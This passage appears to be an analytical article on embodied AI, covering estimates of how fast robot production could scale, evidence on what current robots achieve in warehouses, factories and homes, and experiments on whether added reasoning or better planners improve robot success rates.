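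The best reply is that better simulation reduces the number of physical tests. Suppose half of a project's time goes on thinking and programming, and half on building and testing physical objects. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would only double the pace. But if it also wrote a simulator good enough to eliminate four fifths of the physical work, the project would take a tenth of the original time. Inference Magazine concedes most of this, and expects very capable AI to keep the number of test cycles low but not to eliminate them.

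The main disagreement about the software step is therefore over how much simulation can replace, and Push-T is a reason not to assume too much. Training in a physics simulator counts as physics-informed learning, so if an AI solved robotics by writing better simulators, both halves of the original claim would come true. However, the reasoning would be done by the AI that wrote the simulators and the physics would be in the simulators, so the robot itself might have neither.

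A reader of the magazine argues instead that a superintelligence could pilot existing robots without doing any research on them. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, and a superintelligence should do at least as well. This is the operator test from the previous section with an AI as the operator, so the robot's body would still limit what it could do. Large models are also slow to respond, so the superintelligence would probably have to train and test a small, fast policy for each robot. The argument is still a good one for the many jobs that people can already do with simple grippers.

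### How fast factories could turn out robots

If the software step succeeded tomorrow, the world would still have very few robots to run it on. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an April study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out the effect of robots building robots. Their estimates are therefore a baseline that people who predict an industrial explosion would expect AI to beat.

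Growth today varies enormously by type of robot:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 42 months |

The figure for arms looks sound. A doubling time of 98 months means growth of about 9% a year, which would give 620,000 arms in 2026. The International Federation of Robotics expects 619,000 robot installations this year, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026), though the two figures may share some data. The humanoid trend is much less reliable, because it starts from a few hundred machines and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, not for work.

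Denain and Rivière first look at historical cases in which demand suddenly jumped. During the surge of the Second World War, the yearly growth multiplier rose from 2.6 to 4.5 for American tank production, from 1.25 to 2.8 for American fighter planes, and from 1.3 to 1.9 for Soviet tanks. In the cases they consider most comparable, the multiplier itself grew by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots now multiplies by about 2.3 a year. A similar surge would raise that to between 3.2 and 5.1, doubling output roughly every five to seven months.

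The choice of cases matters. American synthetic rubber production, which started from almost nothing, grew by a factor of 4.65 a year, while the war in Ukraine raised the growth multiplier for small attack drones by only a fifth. It is also unclear whether robot production would grow faster or slower than wartime production did. Robots that could replace workers would attract far more money than tanks did, but wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

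Denain and Rivière also look for what would run out, starting with factories. Building a new one takes 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 if rushed, and over two years in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in the United States takes 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. That estimate relies on a target set by Agility, a humanoid maker, which hopes to build 10,000 robots a year in a factory that currently makes 150 to 500. They discount the target by 40%, which gives an output per square foot close to that of car factories.

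Most parts would not limit humanoid production. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year. If nobody else bought any, that would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times current output. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could expand reducer supply 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

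Better hands would make this shortage worse. Tesla's latest humanoid design has around 50 actuators per hand, and if other makers did the same, each robot might need three times as many reducers. The same supply would then be enough for only about 2 to 5 million robots a year. So if general-purpose robots need human-like hands, we should expect fewer robots, at least at first.

Putting these limits together, Denain and Rivière imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027 and estimate the yearly rate of production three years later:

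- **Humanoids:** 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck.
- **Four-legged robots:** 2 to 5 million is clearly achievable, and 8 to 15 million is their central estimate.
- **Drones:** 100 to 200 million seems achievable, and 300 to 500 million is ambitious but physically plausible. Makers can expand without purpose-built factories, as Ukraine showed.
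- **Wheeled robots:** the historical cases point to somewhere between 150 and 600 million.

They give no such total for robotic arms, but suggest a surge could shorten the doubling time for mature robot types, including arms, to 10 to 16 months.

Denain and Rivière's staffing figures also show why robots that build robots might matter less at the start than later. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, or at most one for every 83 robots made each year, and there are enough people to fill those jobs. Robot labour would save money, but the early delays come from construction and parts. An AI that planned the work better could help from the start, which fits Forethought's view that the explosion begins with AI directing people. Denain and Rivière expect robot labour to shorten the timeline only after the first few waves of production.

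### A path to 100 million humanoids

How long would it take to get from 16,000 humanoids a year to a fleet of 100 million? If production doubles every T years while its yearly rate rises from P to Q, the number of robots made along the way is

(Q − P) × T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × T × (Q − P)

Suppose robot production follows Denain and Rivière's scenario and reaches 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. Demand then surges, and three years later production reaches 7.5 million a year, the middle of their plausible range. Production therefore doubles every 0.57 years, and factories make 1.44 × 0.57 × 7.3 million, or about 6 million, robots in those three years. After 2030, suppose output doubles every year, the pace *AI 2027* assumes for a robot economy that supplies itself.

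| Period | Yearly rate at the end | Made in the period | Total made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2027 | 0.2 million | 0.2 million | 0.2 million |
| 2028–2030 | 7.5 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| 2031 | 15 million | 11 million | 17 million |
| 2032 | 30 million | 22 million | 39 million |
| 2033 | 60 million | 43 million | 82 million |

The total passes 100 million around April 2034. Breakdowns would make the working fleet only slightly smaller while growth is this fast, since about half the robots would be less than a year old. If each one worked 20 hours a day, every day, at a person's pace, the fleet would do the work of 350 million people on 40-hour weeks. That would certainly change the economy, though billions of people do physical work.

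The date depends far more on whether growth continues than on how many robots factories are making by the end of 2030. If they were making only 1.5 million a year by then, instead of 7.5 million, yearly doubling would still bring the total to 100 million by mid-2036, a little over two years later. If they reached 7.5 million a year and then stopped expanding, it would take until 2043. These dates all assume that robots become good enough to cause the surge in 2027. Each year of delay in the software would push the dates back by about a year.

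In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028. That rate would be unremarkable if it included simple machines, because the world already makes about 4 million drones and wheeled robots a month. If it counts only robots capable of general work, it is slightly above what Denain and Rivière find plausible for humanoids two years later.

The two timelines differ almost entirely over whether superintelligent management could make everything happen five times as fast, which would shrink Denain and Rivière's three years to about seven months. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, which was remarkably quick, and a fivefold speed-up would cut that to about seven weeks. *AI 2027* relies mainly on converting existing plants, but Ford needed eight to ten months to switch its Louisville factory to electric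 vehicles, so a conversion would have to take two months at most. Perfect planning could eliminate much of the waiting, but production would also require about 24 times as many reducers as the world makes for humanoids of today's design, or a new robot that doesn't need them.

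## What robots can already do

Plans to build millions of robots matter only if the robots can do useful work. What robots can do today also tests the claim that embodied AI "requires" breakthroughs. On the strictest reading of "requires", the claim is false for any level of ability that existing methods have already reached. The claim concerns advances still to come, so it excludes the planners built on language models and the balance controllers trained in physics simulators that many robots now use, though a supporter could call these part of the breakthroughs.

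### Fourteen tasks on one scale

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed how well robots perform 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, they judged the best robot of any shape, excluding robots that follow a script or a remote operator. They gave the task one of five grades based on the robot's reliability, speed and cost, and on whether it coped with new objects and places.

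| Grade | What it takes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality | Picking warehouse items; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
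| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals |

Three of the four tasks in real use are navigation, which can succeed despite small errors. A robot can cross a room even if it is 10 centimetres off, but it can't pick up a glass if its hand is that far off.

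The totals don't show what share of human work robots can do, because Rivière and Denain chose tasks partly because they had enough demonstrations to judge. The requirements are also stricter for some tasks than for others. To pass the cooking task, a robot must learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, while the underwater task doesn't involve handling objects.

Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer to new tasks and settings is the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot tuned for one task in one setting, and they advise readers not to assume that it would work elsewhere unless someone has shown that it does. A warehouse robot can work without much transfer because the owner can arrange the building around it, but a household robot needs transfer because people buy new pans and move the furniture. This need for transfer separates the adaptable threshold from the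 fixed-job threshold.

They consider speed less important. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but can work 20 hours a day. At that schedule, a robot can be up to 2.5 times slower than a person and still match an eight-hour shift. Figure's package-sorting robot, which was about four times slower than a worker, would do only five hours of human work in a 20-hour day. That shortfall matters to a warehouse, but much less to someone who is out while the robot folds the laundry.

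### Four jobs, from easy to hard

**Warehouse picking.** To pass this task, a robot has to move items of very different weight and fragility with over 99% reliability. Amazon's Vulcan works at close to human speed in an area without people, and calls for help with items it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes from containers, though an employee has to position it first. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. A robot that picks 5,000 items a day would fail 50 times a day at 99% reliability and 5 times at 99.9%. Interviews are weaker evidence than a published test, but companies have kept these robots in real warehouses.

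**Towel folding.** A robot from Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at about 60% of human speed and with a 99.4% success rate. Dyna's system then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Towels from a commercial laundry are much alike. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. No robot was folding the full range of household clothes commercially, so Rivière and Denain graded laundry as validated in the lab.

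**Kitchen cleaning.** The job is to load and start the dishwasher, clean other items and put them away, and wipe the surfaces. No robot had done all three, so there is no success rate for the whole job. Figure's robot loaded dishes and added detergent about 40% more slowly than a person, but didn't handle forks or knives. Physical Intelligence's robots wiped counters and scrubbed a greasy pan. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Helix 02, the system in Figure's dishwasher video, depended on data from the places where the robot would later work. That largely settles the earlier doubt about the video, which shows a robot doing a fixed job.

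**Furniture assembly.** The robot has to build a piece of IKEA furniture it hasn't trained on, within four times the time an average person takes. The closest attempt is a Berkeley robot that holds planks in place while a person drives in all the screws. It works with only one type of plank, and the last plank had specially made handles.

The jobs from picking to furniture involve progressively more steps and more varied objects. The grades alone aren't enough to tell whether the difficulty comes from the number of steps, as a supporter of reasoning could argue, or from the variety of objects, as a supporter of data could.

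### Factories

BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, had one of the longest humanoid trials. According to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure's previous robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours during 2025. It averaged about one part every 50 seconds and ran for a little under 30 hours a week. BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that the robot did the same operation throughout, while the people around it switched tasks and dealt with anything unusual.

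Newer figures show quick improvement on similar jobs. Xiaomi's humanoid supplies special nuts on an electric-car line. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports that its success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July, compared with about 99% for people. The failure rate fell almost fivefold in those four months. The robot has also reached 90% on two newer jobs, sorting console panels and folding empty containers. Xiaomi has not disclosed exactly how it counts attempts or how often people had to step in.

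At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, about a dozen robots from Leju Robotics load and unload parts with a success rate above 98%, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They take 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes 15. At that speed, a robot running 20 hours a day would handle about as many parts as a worker does in an eight-hour shift. But the robots logged only about 1,000 hours in a year. If that is the total for all of them, each worked the equivalent of about two 40-hour weeks.

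AgiBot's 99.99% success rate on an electronics line is the most striking of these claims. So few failures in nearly 65,000 operations imply a true failure rate of at most about 0.02%, so luck can't explain the result. The definition of an "operation" matters more. The robots worked for just over 60 hours and completed one operation about every 3.3 seconds, which suggests several robots, very small operations, or both. If one product took 20 operations, 99.99% per operation would mean 99.8% per product. AgiBot broadcast the work live, so it is unlikely to have invented the result, but the company announced the rate itself. 董 also cautions that such figures show stability in standardised work, not general ability in open surroundings.

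Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTECH admits its Walker S2 achieves only 30% to 50% of a human worker's productivity. This figure deserves more trust than a flattering one would, because it comes from the company itself. Marco Wang, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, told the article's source that many Chinese deployments are still proof-of-concept demonstrations.

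### Homes

The most important new evidence on transfer comes from Figure, which in September 2026 published a test of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes around San Francisco where the company had collected no data. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold towels, or make a bed, using toys, towels and bedding that were not in its task training. Under the rules Infobae describes, the robot had at most a minute per toy, a folded towel's corners had to lie within an inch of one another, and partial success earned no credit. An attempt also counted as a failure if a person intervened for safety.

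Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%). Figure also tested an otherwise identical model without pretraining on Index, the company's collection of recordings of people. That model succeeded about 9% of the time (Леви gives 8.3%).

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* emphasises that the robot had practised all three chores elsewhere. The test therefore shows transfer to new places and objects, which the adaptable threshold requires, but not to new tasks. The robot's success rate was 56% for whole tasks but higher for single actions. If tidying succeeded at the average rate, the robot must have handled each of 14 toys correctly about 96% of the time.

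The robots made an average of 14 attempts per home. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the 56% figure would be about 5 percentage points. If attempts in the same home tended to have the same result, it would be closer to 18. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results had not been independently peer reviewed. The comparison between the two models is more convincing than the 56% figure because both models faced the same conditions and the evaluation was blind.

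Commercial robots are less independent than this test might suggest. 1X is taking orders for its NEO home robot at $20,000, or $499 a month, and Salvador reports that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores. X Square Robot has launched a cleaning service in Shenzhen and Beijing in which robots work alongside human cleaners. A promotional article in Khaleej Times doesn't say how much of the cleaning the robots do, but it reports that one of the company's models completed more than 80% of attempts on 4 of 17 real-robot tasks without extra training for each task.

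Independent tests are less encouraging. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, says that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, traces this figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of long household activities in which the best system completed 12.4% of tasks in full. BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulation, so the figure doesn't measure how physical robots perform. On RLBench, a simulated benchmark of shorter tasks, Stanford HAI reports a success rate of 89.4%. The difference in task length helps reconcile the two results, since a robot with an 89.4% chance of completing each short task would complete 19 in a row about 12% of the time.

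Independent tests on physical robots are rare because they are expensive. Someone has to own the robot and put the objects back in place after each attempt. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes one solution, RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of policies on their own robots. Some teams apparently gamed it by signing up to evaluate policies and then often not finishing.

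### Roads

Rivière and Denain describe robotaxis as the best-known success in navigation, though they didn't grade them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, ran about 450,000 robotaxi trips a week in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. If one trip in 1,000 went badly wrong, there would be 450 such trips a week, and passengers, police and journalists would surely notice.

Robotaxis are the best evidence that a machine can cope with unfamiliar situations well enough to provide a commercial service, because city streets constantly produce new combinations of vehicles, pedestrians and roadworks. But robotaxis operate in limited areas, sometimes with human monitoring. They also succeed by avoiding contact with objects, so they provide little evidence about whether a robot could move things around in a crowded kitchen cupboard.

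### The sprinter that could not stop

In August 2026 the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. It then crashed into a padded barrier. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes staff spraying fallen robots with fire extinguishers and carrying almost all the runners away on stretchers. Tiangong Ultra had won the previous year's race in 21.5 seconds, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026).

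Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*, explains the crash as a gap between two layers of robot control. The layer that keeps a robot balanced has advanced much faster than the layer that turns perception into action, which does not yet handle unexpected events reliably. (Asséo invests in robotics and helps sell AgiBot's robots in Europe.) But the barrier can hardly have been unexpected. Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint* reports that the robot, a model built for athletics, navigated using a map of the track and had also crashed in the semifinal.

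The difficulty of braking is a likelier explanation. The robot averaged 11.6 metres per second. If it slowed at a steady 3 metres per second squared, it would need v²/2a = 11.6²/(2 × 3), or about 22 metres, to stop, and it would have to stay balanced throughout. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre that built the robot, told Yicai Global (*Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails*, 2026) that controlling motion becomes extremely challenging at very high speeds. The medal also went to the fastest robot, so engineers had less reason to work on stopping. None of this suggests the robot needed better reasoning.

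### Why robots fail

The table sorts some well-described failures by apparent cause. The causes are judgements based on brief public accounts, and most failures have at least one other plausible explanation.

| Failure | Apparent cause | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid watering plants pours onto the leaves and floor | Physical prediction: where the water will go | Missing experience |
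| A robot laces shoes 70% of the time in an easy set-up but 40% in a messy one, despite more demonstrations | Physical prediction: how a loose lace moves | Touch |
| Leju's robots could not grip bearings steadily at first | Touch: how hard to squeeze | Missing experience |
| Factory humanoids slow down or stop when a part or its position changes | Missing experience | Planning |
| No robot has assembled unfamiliar flat-pack furniture | Planning: many steps that depend on one another | Touch, hardware, too few attempts |
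| A one-armed cleaning robot cannot close a rubbish bag | Hardware | None likely |
| A person has to change the Walker S2's hands between tasks | Hardware | None likely |
| Beijing's sprinters hit the barrier | Hardware or motion control | Physical prediction |

Hardware failures are the easiest to identify. The other kinds of failure overlap because one mistake can cause another. If a planner tells a robot to lift the wrong bowl and the stack collapses, an observer sees a failure of physical prediction, although the error was in the plan. Some failures have a different cause, such as poor perception. Gao Naixiang, an engineer at the robot maker Unitree, told Yicai Global that robots at the Games also misidentified their targets.

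A better way to find the cause of a failure is to see what fixes it. About 15,000 practice grasps, along with adjustments to the grip force and the model, fixed Leju's problem with bearings, which had looked like a touch problem. In the Figure test, pretraining on recordings of people cut the failure rate from 91% to 44%, so missing experience caused roughly half of the original failures. The recordings may have taught the model some physics, but nobody had to build physical laws into it.

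The available evidence probably understates failures of planning. Companies choose jobs that need little planning, and in a warehouse or car plant, engineers have already done most of it. Cooking and furniture assembly, the two tasks at the bottom of Rivière and Denain's scale, both involve long plans. Researchers could measure how much planning contributes to failures by letting a person choose each step while the robot carries it out, as in the coached air-fryer demonstration. If the success rate rose from 20% to 80%, planning would be the main problem, but if it stayed near 20%, a better planner would hardly help.

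### The claim at each threshold

Conventional industrial robots already do fixed jobs without breakthroughs in reasoning or physics-informed learning, which refutes the strict claim that embodied AI needs those breakthroughs first. Salvador cites a count of five million such robots at work in 2025. Newer machines can also pick varied items and fold towels commercially. Their remaining problems are mostly speed, hardware and rare errors.

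**Adaptable machines.** Robotaxis are arguably adaptable enough within their service areas, so the strict claim that breakthroughs must come first looks false for driving. The question is still open for housework. Helix 2.5 shows real transfer with existing methods, but few people would keep a robot that fails at 44% of its chores. Cutting that to 1% would require halving the failure rate between five and six times, and pretraining on Index halved it about once. If more recordings keep halving it, the claim will prove false for housework too. If success rates stall at 80% or 90% however much data companies add, the case that a breakthrough is needed will be much stronger.

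**General workers.** No robot is close to doing most manual work, so the strict claim can't be disproved by pointing to current robots. But hardware failures such as the one-armed robot's are evidence against better reasoning and physics-informed learning being enough.

Output per dollar also matters for economy-wide change. At the Walker S2's current productivity, a factory would need two or three of the robots to replace one worker on the same hours. It would need fewer if the robots worked longer shifts or had hands that nobody has to change.

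## Whether better reasoning makes better robots

If poor reasoning is the main thing holding robots back, experiments should show that adding reasoning to a robot, with nothing else changed, raises its success rate, and that robots with stronger reasoning models do better. People who blame data, touch or hardware expect both effects to be small, except on tasks that are mostly puzzles with some physical handling.

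A robot can fail at a step by choosing the wrong action or by carrying out the right one badly. If it chooses correctly 70% of the time and carries out correct choices successfully 70% of the time, it gets 49% of its steps right (0.7 × 0.7). A perfect planner would raise that only to 70%, so it matters whether an experiment improved the robot's choices or its execution.

### Where reasoning enters a robot

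Helix 02, the system in the dishwasher video, has three parts, which Figure calls System 0, System 1 and System 2.

System 0, a small network of 10 million parameters, handles balance. It learned from over 1,000 hours of human movement and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Its inputs are joint positions and the motion of the body, with no language. System 1 takes input from the cameras, fingertip sensors and joint positions and sets a target for every joint. System 2 interprets the scene and the request and plans the order of the steps, such as walking to the dishwasher, opening it and carrying the bowls to the counter. It doesn't plan footsteps. For each step of the task, it sends System 1 a latent, a list of numbers that encodes what to do.

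System 2 therefore does most of the reasoning, in the sense of working out intermediate steps. It is hard to tell from a video how much reasoning a robot is doing. The robot closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full, for example, but it may have learned this from a person's demonstration in the training data rather than worked it out itself.

The faster loops run too quickly for reasoning in words. A VLA called OpenVLA outputs 7 tokens for each movement. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues trained a version that writes out its reasoning first, which takes 350 tokens. If the robot's computer generates 350 tokens a second, the original can move 50 times a second and the reasoning version once. A glass that slips off a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in 0.43 seconds, before the reasoning version could respond. Writing 350 tokens before every update of a 200 Hz policy would require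 70,000 tokens a second. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) also says such policies are slow because they must finish the text before they can produce the action.

Models can be too slow even to judge whether a robot has finished a step. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tested models that watch a robot at five frames a second and report success or failure. They often took so long to answer that the scene had already changed.

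### Writing out the steps before moving

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test of the first prediction. The researchers trained OpenVLA twice on the same robot recordings. One version output movements directly, while the other generated text before each movement, giving the task, a plan, the current subtask, a direction such as "move left", the gripper's position in the image, and the names and positions of the objects. Other AI models had generated the training text for the recordings, so the researchers needed no new robot data.

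They then tested each version 314 times on a real robot arm. Reasoning raised the success rate from 44% to 66% with the usual camera position, and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one. A third version, which wrote only about plans and subtasks, had a 48% success rate with both camera positions. These differences are too large to be due to chance and are good evidence for the first prediction.

The results for single tasks are noisier because each task had about 11 attempts per camera position. With the usual camera, the success rate for putting "the edible object" in a bowl rose from 25% to 88%. Wiping a plate or pan stayed at 50%. Putting a mushroom in a tall cup, which requires precise movement but little reasoning, fell from 80% to 30%. These results suggest that reasoning helped the robot choose the right object much more than it helped the robot handle it.

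A second experiment supports this. The reasoning version succeeded only 32% of the time on three of the hardest tasks. A person was then allowed to interrupt once with a remark, such as where the screwdriver was, and ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning accordingly. Success rose by 48%, presumably meaning percentage points, which would put the rate at about 80%. The arm could evidently already make most of the movements these tasks required.

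To save time, Zawalski and colleagues also let the robot keep the same plan for five movements. In a test of only 25 attempts, this made it 24% faster and no less successful. That is a small gain given that the reasoning made the output 50 times as long.

### Which kind of reasoning helps

The best recent test of what a robot should reason about is *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Xiaomi Robotics, Tsinghua University and seven other institutions. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to write out different kinds of reasoning before acting, and measured its success on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with unfamiliar objects and indirect instructions. The model succeeded 19% of the time without any reasoning.

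| What the model writes before acting | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The goal | −1.2 |
| A plan | −0.8 |
| The current subtask | −0.6 |
| An explanation | −1.0 |
| Boxes around the objects | −1.4 |
| The next movement, in words | +4.1 |
| The path the gripper should take through the image | +4.8 |
| All of these and the gripper's position | +8.2 |

The small drops may be due to chance, but ordinary planning did not help by itself, while describing the movement did. The full combination did better than any single item, so plans may be useful once something connects them to a movement. These results count against the view that a better abstract planner would be enough.

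Adding more written reasoning from other robot datasets made this kind of model worse. When the researchers used four datasets, its score on familiar tasks fell by 3.6 points. They attribute the drop to errors in the automatic labels, and say that an error early in the text disrupts the movement that follows.

Their own model, ERVLA, avoids this by outputting movements directly, without reasoning, when the robot runs. Its training included written reasoning only some of the time. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test with altered cameras, lighting and layouts, it scored 86.9%, compared with 70.8% for the same design trained without any reasoning. On VLABench, it scored 53.2%, compared with 40.9%.

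It isn't clear whether reasoning deserves the credit for this. The examples of reasoning clearly helped, but the finished robot doesn't write down any intermediate steps. It may work them out internally, or it may just have learned to notice the right things in the picture. If both count as reasoning, it is hard to name a successful robot that doesn't reason.

The researchers compared ERVLA on real robots with Physical Intelligence's π0.5, whose training also included some reasoning. The two did about equally well when the instruction named the object in a clean scene (96% and 97%) and when there were distracting objects (44% and 45%). ERVLA did better on indirect instructions, such as putting away the object that is not a fruit (42% against 31%), and slightly better on long tasks (38% against 35%).

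That pattern fits the idea that reasoning helps with choosing. But with about 50 attempts at each level, a gap of 11 points could easily be due to chance. Several of the percentages are also odd numbers, although the researchers describe five attempts at each of five instructions per level, perhaps in two task families, which could produce only even percentages.

### Changing the planner and keeping the robot

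*Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports two kinds of test, both on real robots. In the first, Google DeepMind's researchers switched the VLA's written thinking on and off. The robots made considerably more progress on multi-step jobs, such as sorting clothes by colour, when it was on. In one run, a water bottle slipped out of a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left, and the VLA's next written thought was to pick it up with the left hand. The progress score gives credit for unfinished tasks, so the gain in progress may be larger than the gain in completed jobs.

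For the second test, the researchers put a separate planner above the VLA that could search the web, break the job into steps, and decide when each step was finished. They tested it on eight long tasks, including packing a suitcase and sorting rubbish by rules the robot had to look up. The VLA made up to 44% progress when it did its own thinking without a planner, and often close to 80% with the best planner.

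This comparison overstates the planner's contribution, because a robot that can't look up the rules is unlikely to follow them. For a fairer comparison, the researchers kept the VLA and the tools the same and changed only the planner. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, against Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained further on "embodied reasoning" such as locating objects and estimating progress.

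| Cause of failure | General planner | Embodied-reasoning planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA fails to carry out the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

This is the clearest evidence that planning can limit a robot. Better plans account for 16.5 of the 22.5 points gained. Movement failures also fell, although the VLA was the same, perhaps because the better planner gave it clearer instructions or easier steps. With the better planner, bad plans and bad movements caused the same number of failures. Even a planner that never made a mistake in choosing steps or judging when they were finished would leave a failure rate of about 9%, unless it also reduced movement failures.

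The better planner's advantage was specific to robots. It scored about as well as similar models on general tests such as science questions and coding. Google DeepMind also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's embodied-reasoning scores barely improved with more reasoning time.

Google updated both halves of the system in 2026. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (2026), released in April, is a new version of the planner. According to devtake's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 is the brain, not the hands*, a secondary account, the planner's accuracy at reading industrial gauges rose from 23% to 86%, or 93% with a feature called agentic vision. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot already uses it on inspection rounds. Better reasoning makes Spot more useful there, because the job is to walk somewhere and understand what is there.

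Gemini Robotics 2, a new VLA, followed in July, along with a planner called ER 2. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* describes the same division of labour as before. Hansen and Xu write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that robots need more than accurate spatial reasoning and "must also think fast". Google DeepMind (2026) has added a safety benchmark that tests whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

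SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new system can do chores with hundreds of steps. If that is typical rather than a best case, it is a big advance on the nine-step job that counted as long in 2025. But the planner and the VLA changed together, so the claim is little evidence of which one made the difference.

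### When a person does the planning

Physical Intelligence has run the test suggested earlier, in which a person chooses each step and the robot carries it out. Its π0.5 model normally does both jobs. Given a command such as "clean the bedroom", it first writes a subtask such as "pick up pillow" and then produces the movements. The company kept the part that produces movements and tried seven ways of choosing the subtasks, in mock homes that the robot had never seen:

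- The full π0.5 model did best.
- In second place was a version that had learned from examples of subtasks but wrote none while working.
- An expert human who chose each subtask did worse than the full model.
- A version with no subtask examples in its training did significantly worse than the top two.
- Removing only the spoken coaching also hurt a lot. In these examples, people had talked a robot through a job step by step, and they made up only about 11% of the high-level examples for mobile robots.
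- Removing images and text from the web hurt the planner too. In a separate test that removed them from the whole model, tidying hardly changed, so this result may be fragile.
- GPT-4, without any training on robot data, did worst.

The human's result is the most surprising, because the company had expected it to be an upper limit. If an expert can't improve on the robot's choice of steps, planning isn't what limits these tasks, which were mostly jobs like putting dishes in a sink. Alternatively, the model's subtasks may match the phrasing and timing its movements were trained on better than a person's instructions do, even when those instructions are sensible.

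GPT-4's failure suggests that a planner's knowledge of its particular robot matters. The company gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a list of the most common subtasks to choose from, so there was little planning left to do. It had far more general knowledge about the world than π0.5, but it lacked knowledge of what this robot could do or what a half-finished subtask looks like through its cameras. GPT-4 was already an old model in 2025, and a current one would surely do better, though this experiment doesn't show how much.

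The second-placed version's result is consistent with ERVLA's. Most of the benefit of subtasks came from training on them, and writing them out at run time added a little more. The planner also sometimes strayed from the task, opening and closing the same drawer several times.

The same paper shows that more varied training data can improve a robot's performance with no change in reasoning. Physical Intelligence trained models on recordings from between 3 and 104 locations, giving each model the same amount of data. Performance in new homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the robot did about as well as one trained in the test homes.

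### Whether a cleverer model makes a better robot

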